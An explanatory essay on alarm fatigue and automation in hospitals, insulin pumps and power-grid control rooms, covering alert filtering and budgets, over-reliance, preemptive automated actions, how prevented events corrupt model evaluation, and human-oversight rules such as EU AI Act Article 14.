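In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, 10% of patients accounted for more than half of the alarms, so changing the settings for those patients alone could make the whole unit quieter.

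In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues tested whether daily safety meetings could reduce alarms in a randomised trial on eight wards of a children's hospital. On four wards, staff used the meetings to review the children with the most alarms and agree on changes. Relative to the other four wards, alarms fell by only 2 per patient per day (95% confidence interval 7 fewer to 6 more). The meetings did help the children discussed, whose alarms fell by 97 a day more than those of children who were not discussed. But staff reviewed fewer than one child per ward per day, too few to affect the ward's total.

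The trial also shows why simple before-and-after studies exaggerate benefits. Alarms fell by 135 a day among the children whom staff discussed, but also by 38 among those they didn't, probably because a child's day with the most alarms tends to be followed by one with fewer. Without the comparison, the meetings would have appeared to cause the whole drop of 135.

Bonafide and colleagues checked for harm, which most such studies don't. This matters because more than half of the agreed changes stopped monitoring the child or limited it to when the child was asleep or unsupervised, which prevents true alarms as well as false ones. The researchers reviewed 26 emergency calls for children whom staff had discussed and judged that none resulted from the changes. Zero harmful events in 580 discussions is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 190.

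Cleveland Clinic cut the number of low-risk patients on heart monitors by 15.5%. There were 126 cardiac arrests across the hospital in the 13 months before the change and 122 afterwards. Even if patient numbers stayed the same, the underlying rate of cardiac arrests could have fallen or risen by as much as about a quarter.

### Models that filter alarms

Software can also suppress alarms that look false. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a 2015 competition where teams wrote such software for alarms on five dangerous heart rhythms, including asystole, in which the heart's electrical activity stops. The best entries suppressed 88% of false alarms but also 8% of true ones. With another 30 seconds of data, they suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones.

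To see what this means on a ward, suppose that 88.8% of these alarms are false, a figure that *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* takes from an earlier study. For every 1,000 alarms, the results would be:

| | False alarms left | True alarms left | True alarms lost | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 888 | 112 | 0 | 11% |
| Immediate filter | 107 | 103 | 9 | 49% |
| Filter with 30 more seconds | 178 | 111 | 1 | 38% |

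The immediate filter has the better PPV. It suppresses 71 more false alarms than the slower one, but also about eight more true ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous rhythm is less than about nine times as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to believe. However, the slower filter's 30-second delay matters to someone whose heart has stopped.

An average can also hide which true alarms a filter removes. One earlier filter removed 59.7% of false alarms and kept every true alarm for most heart rhythms, but it removed 9.4% of true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal.

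In filter studies, researchers can count how many true alarms the filter removes, because experts have already labelled the alarm in each recording as true or false. The recordings can't show whether nurses answer the remaining alarms any faster. Ward studies can, but few of them checked whether the alarms they removed were true.

### Setting an alert budget

Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose deciding how many alerts staff can handle before choosing a predictive model's alert threshold. Hospitals usually choose the threshold first and then find out how many alerts it produces. In the paper's example, software scores every patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, or 120 scores a day. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a positive predictive value (PPV) of 20%, roughly five of the six daily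 alerts need no action.

If the staff will accept no more than two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be right, the model can alert on at most 2 of 120 scores (1.7%), and its PPV must be at least 33%.

The budget shows the workload but not the number of missed patients. Six alerts a day with a PPV of 20% include 1.2 correct ones, while two a day with a PPV of 33% include about 0.67. The unit would therefore meet both of its targets but lose around 195 correct alerts a year, or 44%. The model would need a PPV of 60% to keep all the correct alerts within two alerts a day. Some of the lost alerts would be repeats for the same patient, so the number of missed patients would be smaller.

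Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend choosing the model that catches the most events within the budget. They would also let the model abstain when its data are poor, as long as the hospital reports how often this happens and how many of those patients deteriorate. They give only illustrative figures and did not test the method on a ward.

Suppressing repeats is probably the easiest way to stay within a limit on alerts, because a second alert an hour after the first seldom gives the nurse new information. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence after each alert would greatly reduce the number from Epic's sepsis model. But if a nurse reasonably judges a patient to be well at noon and the patient gets much worse at three, the silence would block the new alert. Lifting the silence when the score rises sharply would reduce that risk but add a few more alerts.

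### Showing urgency, likelihood and reasons

When warnings all look alike, people have to work out which ones matter. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two American hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital that sorted them into levels of severity and 10% at the hospital that did not.

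For the most severe interactions, clinicians accepted 100% of alerts at the hospital that used levels and 34% at the one that didn't. The 100% is weak evidence that clinicians paid attention, because the software at that hospital didn't let them go ahead with those orders. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways, and accepting an alert isn't always right. A more useful measure is how often staff wrongly dismiss an alert. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cite a study in several American hospitals in which inappropriate overrides were less common when kidney-related drug alerts took account of the patient's circumstances.

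A warning can also show how likely the event is. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had participants do a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers signalled an event. A colour or a spoken phrase indicated how probable the event was. The displays could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load. However, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels of alert over two in their cockpit experiments.

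In an invented example, a model sends 100 alerts, of which 20 are right, and labels each by likelihood. It labels 20 alerts "high", 12 of them right, and 80 "low", 8 of them right. A nurse with time for only 20 checks would find 12 sick patients by checking the "high" alerts and about 4 by choosing at random. But if the nurse learns to ignore "low" alerts even on quiet days, the 8 sick patients with those alerts get no help from the system. A hospital that introduces likelihood levels should therefore also measure how staff respond to the lowest one.

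Giving reasons for an alert is harder to justify as a safeguard, because explanations didn't help clinicians spot wrong advice in the experiments. Explanations may still save time by showing a nurse where to look first. The San Diego sepsis alerts list the main factors behind each score, but the researchers didn't compare them with alerts that had no list.

### Deciding first, and giving a reason

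People who decide for themselves before seeing an AI's suggestion should find it easier to notice when the suggestion is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

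Recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's may make professionals more stubborn as well as more independent. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step didn't make them slower. Whether this step helps therefore depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the radiologist.

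This remedy suits X-rays better than predictive alerts, because an alert arrives before anyone has asked for the nurse's judgment. A ward could have nurses record at the start of each shift which patients worry them, and show them the model's scores only afterwards. That would also leave a record of patients who worried the nurses but got low risk scores from the model.

Software can also ask people to justify ignoring its advice. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial in which some clinicians had to type a reason for prescribing an antibiotic that guidelines advised against, and the reason then appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in this group and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. After adjustment, the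 prompt accounted for a drop of about 7 percentage points. It probably worked in large part because a colleague might read the reason later, so a drop-down menu that nobody reads may only add a click.

Making an alert harder to dismiss can also harm patients when the clinician's order is right. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked a risky combination of an antibiotic and the blood thinner warfarin. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, a harm that the rate of dropped orders did not measure.

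### Training that includes failures

Stirner and colleagues found only one randomised trial, which tested a training course with 93 intensive-care nurses in China. Those who took the course reported significantly less alarm fatigue. The trial measured fatigue with a questionnaire, so nurses who had just learned what good alarm management looks like may have changed their answers more than their behaviour.

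Showing people software's mistakes during training seems more promising than only telling them it can make mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the software make mistakes, while the others only heard that it might. Those who saw the mistakes went on to check more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, but still not all of it. The experiment measured checking directly and included a wrong diagnosis, so it is a much better test of over-reliance than a questionnaire. However, it was small and short, and did not test how long the effect lasts.

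The effect of drills probably depends on what staff practise. Drills in which the system misses an event should make staff less likely to assume that no alert means no problem. Drills with many false alarms could teach them to ignore alerts, which would add to the fatigue the hospital is trying to reduce.

### When one remedy undermines another

Removing false alarms makes a system more accurate, which gives people less reason to check for themselves. The flight-simulator experiments gave some sign that people do check less, but the ward trials don't show whether nurses do, because none of them measured how often staff looked at patients whose monitors were quiet.

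Wider limits also change what a silent monitor means. With a 90% limit, silence means the patient's oxygen saturation is above 90%, but with an 80% limit, the patient could have been at 82% for hours. Taenzer and Blike found that their patients spent about 6% of the time below 90%, so such low readings are not rare. A nurse who moves from a ward with the old limit to one with the new limit could easily assume that silence still means the patient is above 90%.

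Remedies for over-reliance can worsen alarm fatigue. Asking staff for a reason makes each alert take longer to handle, which is bearable for two alerts a day but not for 50. A hospital would do better to cut the number of alerts first and ask for reasons only for the few that remain. It should then check on patients who triggered no alert, since staff may now neglect them.

### What control rooms have tried

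Control-room tests are much rarer, and most used simulators. Researchers tested alarm priorities in the simulated chemical plant, and Bahner's training experiment also used a process-control simulation, but neither involved a power grid.

On real grids, companies have mostly tried to send fewer alarms. OG&E in Oklahoma did this by sorting messages by whether they required action. Hemmati and colleagues didn't count the faults operators might have missed without the removed messages. TenneT's table of switching plans is meant to reduce over-reliance instead, but the test of it included no bad plan.

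The industry target of 150 alarms a day already gives grid companies something like an alert budget, but applying it to predictions would be difficult. California's software simulates about 2,200 failures every five minutes, or 633,600 a day, so it could warn about only one result in 4,200 and stay within the target. Grid operators can't raise the threshold and accept more misses, as a hospital can, because the N-1 rule covers every one of those failures.

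For a grid, it is better to combine warnings. If the same line would overload after any of 12 failures, and the software finds this again every five minutes all afternoon, the operator needs one message that lists the 12 failures and changes only when the forecast does. A company could test this in a simulator by hiding a new, more serious overload in the list and measuring how long operators take to notice it.

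## Systems that act on a prediction before a person does

Fewer alarms, better training and alert budgets all leave the response to a person, but software can also respond by itself. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin when it predicts that the wearer's blood glucose will soon fall too low. This is a preemptive action, which is a response to a prediction before the predicted event occurs.

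### From advice to action without review

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing happens | A sepsis alert, or TenneT's table of switching plans |
| Action after approval | Nothing happens | Software prepares a switching sequence and waits for the operator to press "OK" |
| Action unless vetoed | The system acts | A pump sounds an alarm for low glucose and stops insulin if the wearer ignores it |
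| Action without review | The system acts | Equipment reconnects a power line after a brief fault |

These arrangements differ most when the operator isn't paying attention. A system that needs approval then does nothing, while one that allows a veto goes ahead. Which is safer depends on whether a needless action or a missed one does more harm.

NERC describes a similar range of operating modes for AI on the grid. It warns that operators can get into the habit of pressing "OK" without reviewing the action. The time between a suggestion and the click is better evidence of review than the click itself, because an operator who approves a switching plan within two seconds can't have checked it.

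A system can be automatic in one part of a job and advisory in another. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four stages: collecting information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out. A sepsis model collects and analyses information on its own and leaves treatment to the staff.

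Grid companies already automate many control actions. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) describes software that adjusts generators' output using automatic forecasts of demand and renewable supply. Other equipment reconnects lines after faults, and special protection schemes make preset changes, such as disconnecting a generator, when a particular failure occurs. Operators still do planned switching by hand and deal with emergencies.

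Marot and colleagues expect that the only events operators manage in real time will be outages that automatic equipment can't fix. These would be rare, so operators would have little recent practice when automation failed and they had to act. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983.

Most newer AI tools still only give advice. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes the tools in TenneT's control room as giving context and recommendations in one direction, from software to operator.

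*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed grid assistant that would warn operators in advance when it had low confidence in its own actions. The warning would give operators time to prepare, but the assistant would still pass them the hardest cases after they had watched it handle the easy ones. It would also give no warning when it was confident and wrong.

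### Slow people and unanswered alerts

The usual argument for automatic action is that people respond too slowly or not at all. Sometimes they are too slow. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish operators had no time to switch reactors by hand in the 2025 blackout, and the expert panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically.

An automatic reactor switch can respond to the measured voltage, however, so it doesn't need a prediction. Predictions are useful largely because they give people more time. San Diego's model predicts sepsis four hours ahead, and TenneT's staff examine the next day's line loadings the evening before. Someone can spend ten minutes checking such a warning and still have time to act. Speed is a good reason for automatic action only if the warning comes very late or nobody is available to respond, for example because the person responsible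 is asleep.

Unanswered alerts are harder to interpret because many of them need no response. Software that acts on every alert also acts on the false alarms a nurse would have dismissed.

Of the ward model's 114 alerts, 16 are right. Suppose treatment does 4 units of good for a patient who needs it and 1 unit of harm to one who doesn't. Software that treated all 114 patients would produce 64 units of good and 98 of harm, a net loss of 34. Now suppose a nurse checks every patient first, and treatment then goes to 12 of the 16 who need it and 10 who don't. If each check subtracts 0.05 units, the net gain is about 32. If the nurse ignored half the alerts at random, the net gain would still be about 16.

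With these figures, automatic treatment would do better than the careful nurse only if its benefit to a patient who needed it were more than about 21 times its harm to one who didn't. The threshold falls to about 9 times for the nurse who ignored half the alerts, and about 6 times for a nurse who ignored every alert. Automation is therefore easier to justify when people respond poorly to alerts, but the treatment still has to be mild compared with the event it prevents.

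A hospital could also automate the check instead of the treatment. For instance, software might have a monitor repeat a blood-pressure reading before anyone decides whether to give a drug, so a false alarm would lead only to an extra measurement.

### When the automation fails

Automation that acts may also make people worse at taking over. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when software does more of the work or takes over later stages of it.

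A 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch covered 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine performance, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. It was also associated with worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. Workload and people's awareness of what was going on both tended to fall as automation increased.

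Six of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis compared software that only supplied information with software that also chose or carried out actions. Among these, the average correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that people perform much worse after a breakdown if the software had been choosing for them, but only two of the six experiments measured this, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The correlations were also based on ranks, so they show how consistently automation harmed performance but give little indication of how much. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

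In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator follow procedures with different amounts of computer support. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures, and their situational awareness rose.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a fair test, because a valve in the simulated plant failed while the support software kept working, and good software should help people deal with a broken valve. Only eight crews worked in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. It did not measure routine performance. The awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings mattered but did not test whether operators knew their current values. Operators also reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation.

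Given the objection about the valve, the experiment seems to provide little evidence about what happens when an AI tool recommends or carries out the wrong action. It is still useful evidence that automation can help professionals when something other than the tool fails, which is probably more common in a well-run plant.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion. They also doubt that researchers can predict performance in a complex system from experiments on simpler ones, because complex systems behave unpredictably. If they are right, results from one nuclear simulator are also a weak guide to what would happen in a grid control room.

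Griffiths and colleagues have since run a larger test, with 204 students in simulated air-traffic control. For half the students, software highlighted all pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software itself resolved conflicts by moving one aircraft higher. Both versions of the software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

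Students whose software acted took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. They didn't resolve significantly fewer of these conflicts, and they raised fewer false alarms, probably because they had far fewer pairs to judge. The delay may not matter if the aircraft are several minutes apart, but it could if the warning comes late. The students with highlighting also practised judging conflicts throughout the session, so this experiment can't separate the effects of lost attention and lack of practice.

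Students were also 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the software had missed for each one-point rise in their own rating of their workload, on a ten-point scale. This is a reason to be careful with systems that hand control back when conditions become difficult, since the operator will often be busiest then.

### Pumps that stop insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, but too much causes low blood glucose, or hypoglycaemia. Severe hypoglycaemia can cause seizures and loss of consciousness, and a sleeping person may not hear an alarm.

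*The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* describes how pump makers automated the response to low glucose in steps. They first linked pumps to continuous glucose sensors with alarms, then made pumps stop insulin at a low reading, and later made them stop it when software predicted a low reading. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* gives the rule for one predictive pump, the MiniMed 640G. It stops insulin when the wearer's glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above a chosen low limit and the software predicts that within 30 minutes it will be no more than 20 mg/dL above that limit. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, the pump stops insulin if the reading is below 130 and predicted to be 80 or lower within 30 minutes.

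If the wearer doesn't intervene, the pump restarts within two hours. Another system, Basal-IQ, can restart as soon as glucose begins to rise. A person chooses the limit in advance and can step in afterwards, but doesn't have to approve each pause.

Pausing insulin is a good task to automate because a needless pause usually does little harm. The main dangers are high glucose and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of treatment in children and adolescents, reports that ketoacidosis was uncommon with pumps that stop insulin at a low reading, and that these pumps reduced low glucose, particularly at night. The two-hour maximum also limits the harm if a sensor is wrong. Giving a drug automatically would be riskier because nobody can remove it from the patient afterwards.

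Insulin pumps that suspend delivery when glucose is low or predicted to be low have better evidence than most hospital alerts. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of these pumps, with 1,130 participants. Ten were randomised trials, and they followed people for two weeks to 12 months. Device makers paid for five trials and gave equipment or other help to three more.

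In seven of the eight studies that reported main results, the primary outcome was the number of low-glucose episodes or the time people spent with low glucose. A sensor can measure both frequently and objectively. Seizures and hospital admissions matter more to patients, but they are so rare that most of these trials, the largest of which had 247 participants, would probably be too small to detect a difference.

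*Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension* examined who benefited most in SMILE, a randomised trial of the MiniMed 640G in adults at high risk. People with the most low-glucose episodes beforehand had the largest reductions. They had the most room to improve, but some of the reduction may be regression to the mean, because the analysis included only people who had the insulin suspension feature. Comparing them with equally affected people in the control group would show how much of the reduction the pump caused.

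A predictive alert can leave the same decision to the wearer. In *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance*, Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues (2019) compared readings from 1,424 people before and after those people switched to a sensor that warns when glucose is predicted to fall to 55 mg/dL or below within 20 minutes. Their previous model had no such alert. All the researchers worked for Dexcom, which makes the sensor, and they excluded anyone who had turned the alert off. The study therefore can't show how well the alert works for people who find it irritating, for whom automatic suspension would make the most difference.

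### Cutting power before a fire

Strong, dry winds can blow branches or broken wires into contact with power lines and start a wildfire. California utilities sometimes switch lines off when they forecast such conditions, a measure they call a public safety power shutoff. Software helps predict the weather and fire risk, but company officials decide whether to cut power. The state's Public Utilities Commission sets rules for these shutoffs and reviews them afterwards.

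In early October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to more than 700,000 customer accounts. An account can cover a whole household, so the number of people without power was much larger. Crews inspected the lines before restoring power, and the company reported more than 100 places with wind damage or other hazards.

That inspection gives unusually direct evidence of what the shutoff prevented. A branch lying across a dead line shows that the line would have been in danger if it had been live. It doesn't prove that there would have been a fire, because many such faults don't start one. It also doesn't show whether the company could have avoided the same faults by switching off fewer lines.

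Shutoffs also miss some dangers. Later that month, the Kincade Fire started in Sonoma County during another shutoff. PG&E had switched off local distribution lines but left a high-voltage transmission line on, and state investigators concluded that PG&E's transmission equipment caused the fire.

The person wearing an insulin pump gets the benefit of its automatic pauses and the harm of needless ones. A power shutoff harms some people to protect others. Someone who needs an electric breathing machine may face immediate danger so that a house many miles away doesn't burn. PG&E also had a financial reason to be cautious about fires, because it had filed for bankruptcy that January with billions of dollars in claims from earlier ones. Having a person decide doesn't remove this conflict of interest. Public rules on when to cut power and a record of who lost it do more to control it than an official's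 approval alone.

### How a successful action spoils the record

When an action prevents the event a model predicted, the prediction can appear to have been wrong. Damage to a power line is still visible after a shutoff, but when a patient doesn't deteriorate after an intervention, there is usually no sign of whether they would have deteriorated without it.

In the ward example, 20 patients will deteriorate without treatment, and the model flags 16 of them. Suppose that action prevents 12 of those 16 events:

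| | Without action | In the record after action |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 114 | 114 |
| Events after an alert | 16 | 4 |
| Events without an alert | 4 | 4 |
| Measured PPV | 14% | 3.5% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model's predictions haven't changed, but its measured PPV falls because the hospital counts the 12 successes as false alarms. Its measured sensitivity also falls because only eight events remain, and the model missed four of them.

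A much worse model could produce the same record. Suppose only eight patients on another ward were going to deteriorate, its model flags four of them, and the action has no effect. That ward also records 114 alerts, four events after an alert and four without one. Its hospital should probably switch the system off, while the first hospital should keep it, but nobody could tell from these totals which hospital is which.

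Managers can make the opposite mistake by counting every alert without an event as a success. They would count 110 successes at each hospital, although the action prevented only 12 events at the first and none at the second.

A model retrained on such records will give lower scores to patients like the 12 who were recorded as stable but would have deteriorated without help. The group's recorded risk is 3.5% instead of 14%. If the hospital acts above a risk of 5%, the retrained model could stop flagging anyone in the group. More patients would then deteriorate, and the next round of training would raise the scores again.

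Leaving the treated patients out of the training data doesn't solve this. If the software acts on every alert, the hospital has to drop all 114 flagged patients, including the clearest cases. The new model would then be trained on the remaining 886 patients. Only four of them deteriorated, and the first model missed all four.

Advisory alerts cause a milder version of the problem. When an anaesthetist treats a patient after a warning from the Hypotension Prediction Index, the treatment changes the outcome that would have tested the prediction. But staff ignore some alerts, which leaves some flagged patients untreated, whereas software that acts on every prediction leaves none. The untreated patients are a biased sample, because staff have reasons for ignoring those alerts.

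### Finding out what would have happened

The most reliable solution is to withhold the action from some cases at random and count how many events follow. The Saudi sepsis trial did something similar by hiding warnings on each ward until its turn to receive them. Three of the ten randomised trials of insulin suspension used a crossover design, in which each person spends time both with and without the treatment.

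Withholding action to measure PPV can do considerable harm. Measuring a PPV of 14% to within five percentage points either way would require about 185 withheld alerts. If the ward withheld action from one alert in ten, collecting them would take around 16,000 patient-days. If action prevents 12 events per 114 alerts, about 20 patients would deteriorate because action was withheld.

Researchers can justify withholding the automatic action in a trial if nobody knows whether it helps, an independent group watches the results, and the trial stops when the answer becomes clear. Withholding it is much harder to justify once good evidence shows a benefit. A hospital could still provide care without the automatic action by showing the alert to a nurse, which would let the trial compare automatic action with an ordinary human response.

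Another design varies the threshold. If the software normally acts at a risk of 10%, the hospital could draw a threshold for each patient at random between 8% and 12%. Everyone above 12% would get the action, nobody below 8% would, and those in between would get it or not depending on the draw. If benefit and harm balance at about 10%, withholding the action from these patients does them little harm on average. However, the results provide almost no evidence about patients at 40% risk, for whom the action matters most.

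Sometimes researchers can create the event a system predicts, under supervision. Abraham, de Bock and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy*, tested a predictive pump system by using exercise or extra insulin to lower the glucose of people with diabetes. This let them observe how the system handled a real fall without waiting for one. Doctors can do this with glucose because they can reverse a fall quickly, but they can't give patients sepsis to test a system that predicts it.

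Grid companies, unlike hospitals, can check whether an action was needed by using the same rerun that would check an alert, but with the action left out of the calculation. If the line would have stayed within its limits, the action was unnecessary under the N-1 rule. This check puts nobody at risk, but an error in the network model could make both the prediction and the check wrong in the same way.

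Randomly withholding an automatic response would be far harder to defend on a power grid than in a hospital. In a hospital trial, each withheld response puts one patient at risk, and that patient may be able to consent. On a grid, leaving a predicted overload alone could black out a city, and leaving lines live at random during a windstorm could start a fire that destroys a town.

Hospitals can still record more than they usually do. Before launch, they can run a model silently to measure its accuracy while nobody acts on its predictions. After launch, they can save each score, the action and its time, and what the nurse or doctor would have done without the software. Researchers can then separate treated from untreated cases and avoid mistaking a prevented event for an ordinary false alarm during retraining, although the records can't show what would have happened without the action.

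### What the law requires of people

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. A planning tool that only suggests switching options may not count as a safety component.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

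The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a pump that stops insulin at night could comply if its wearer can override it. An operator can also satisfy the Act's wording by having a stop button and knowing about automation bias, yet still miss a bad plan, since awareness alone did little to protect people in the experiments.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Anyone planning to deploy such a system should check which dates now apply.

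The United States has no general federal duty of human oversight for AI in hospitals and control rooms. The Food and Drug Administration regulates insulin pumps as medical devices, including pumps that suspend delivery automatically. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from device regulation. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. This safeguard depends on them doing the review and noticing errors. In the experiments with biased AI predictions, clinicians followed wrong advice even when they saw explanations.

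North American grid standards require certified operators in control rooms and make transmission operators responsible for keeping the grid reliable, but they don't specify how closely an operator must examine an AI recommendation. They are stricter about special protection schemes, now officially called "remedial action schemes". Under the standard PRC-012-2, a regional coordinator reviews each scheme before it enters service. If the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, its owners must help analyse what happened, normally within 120 days. A similar rule for AI that acts on predictions would cover misses as well as needless actions, but someone would first have to notice the misses.
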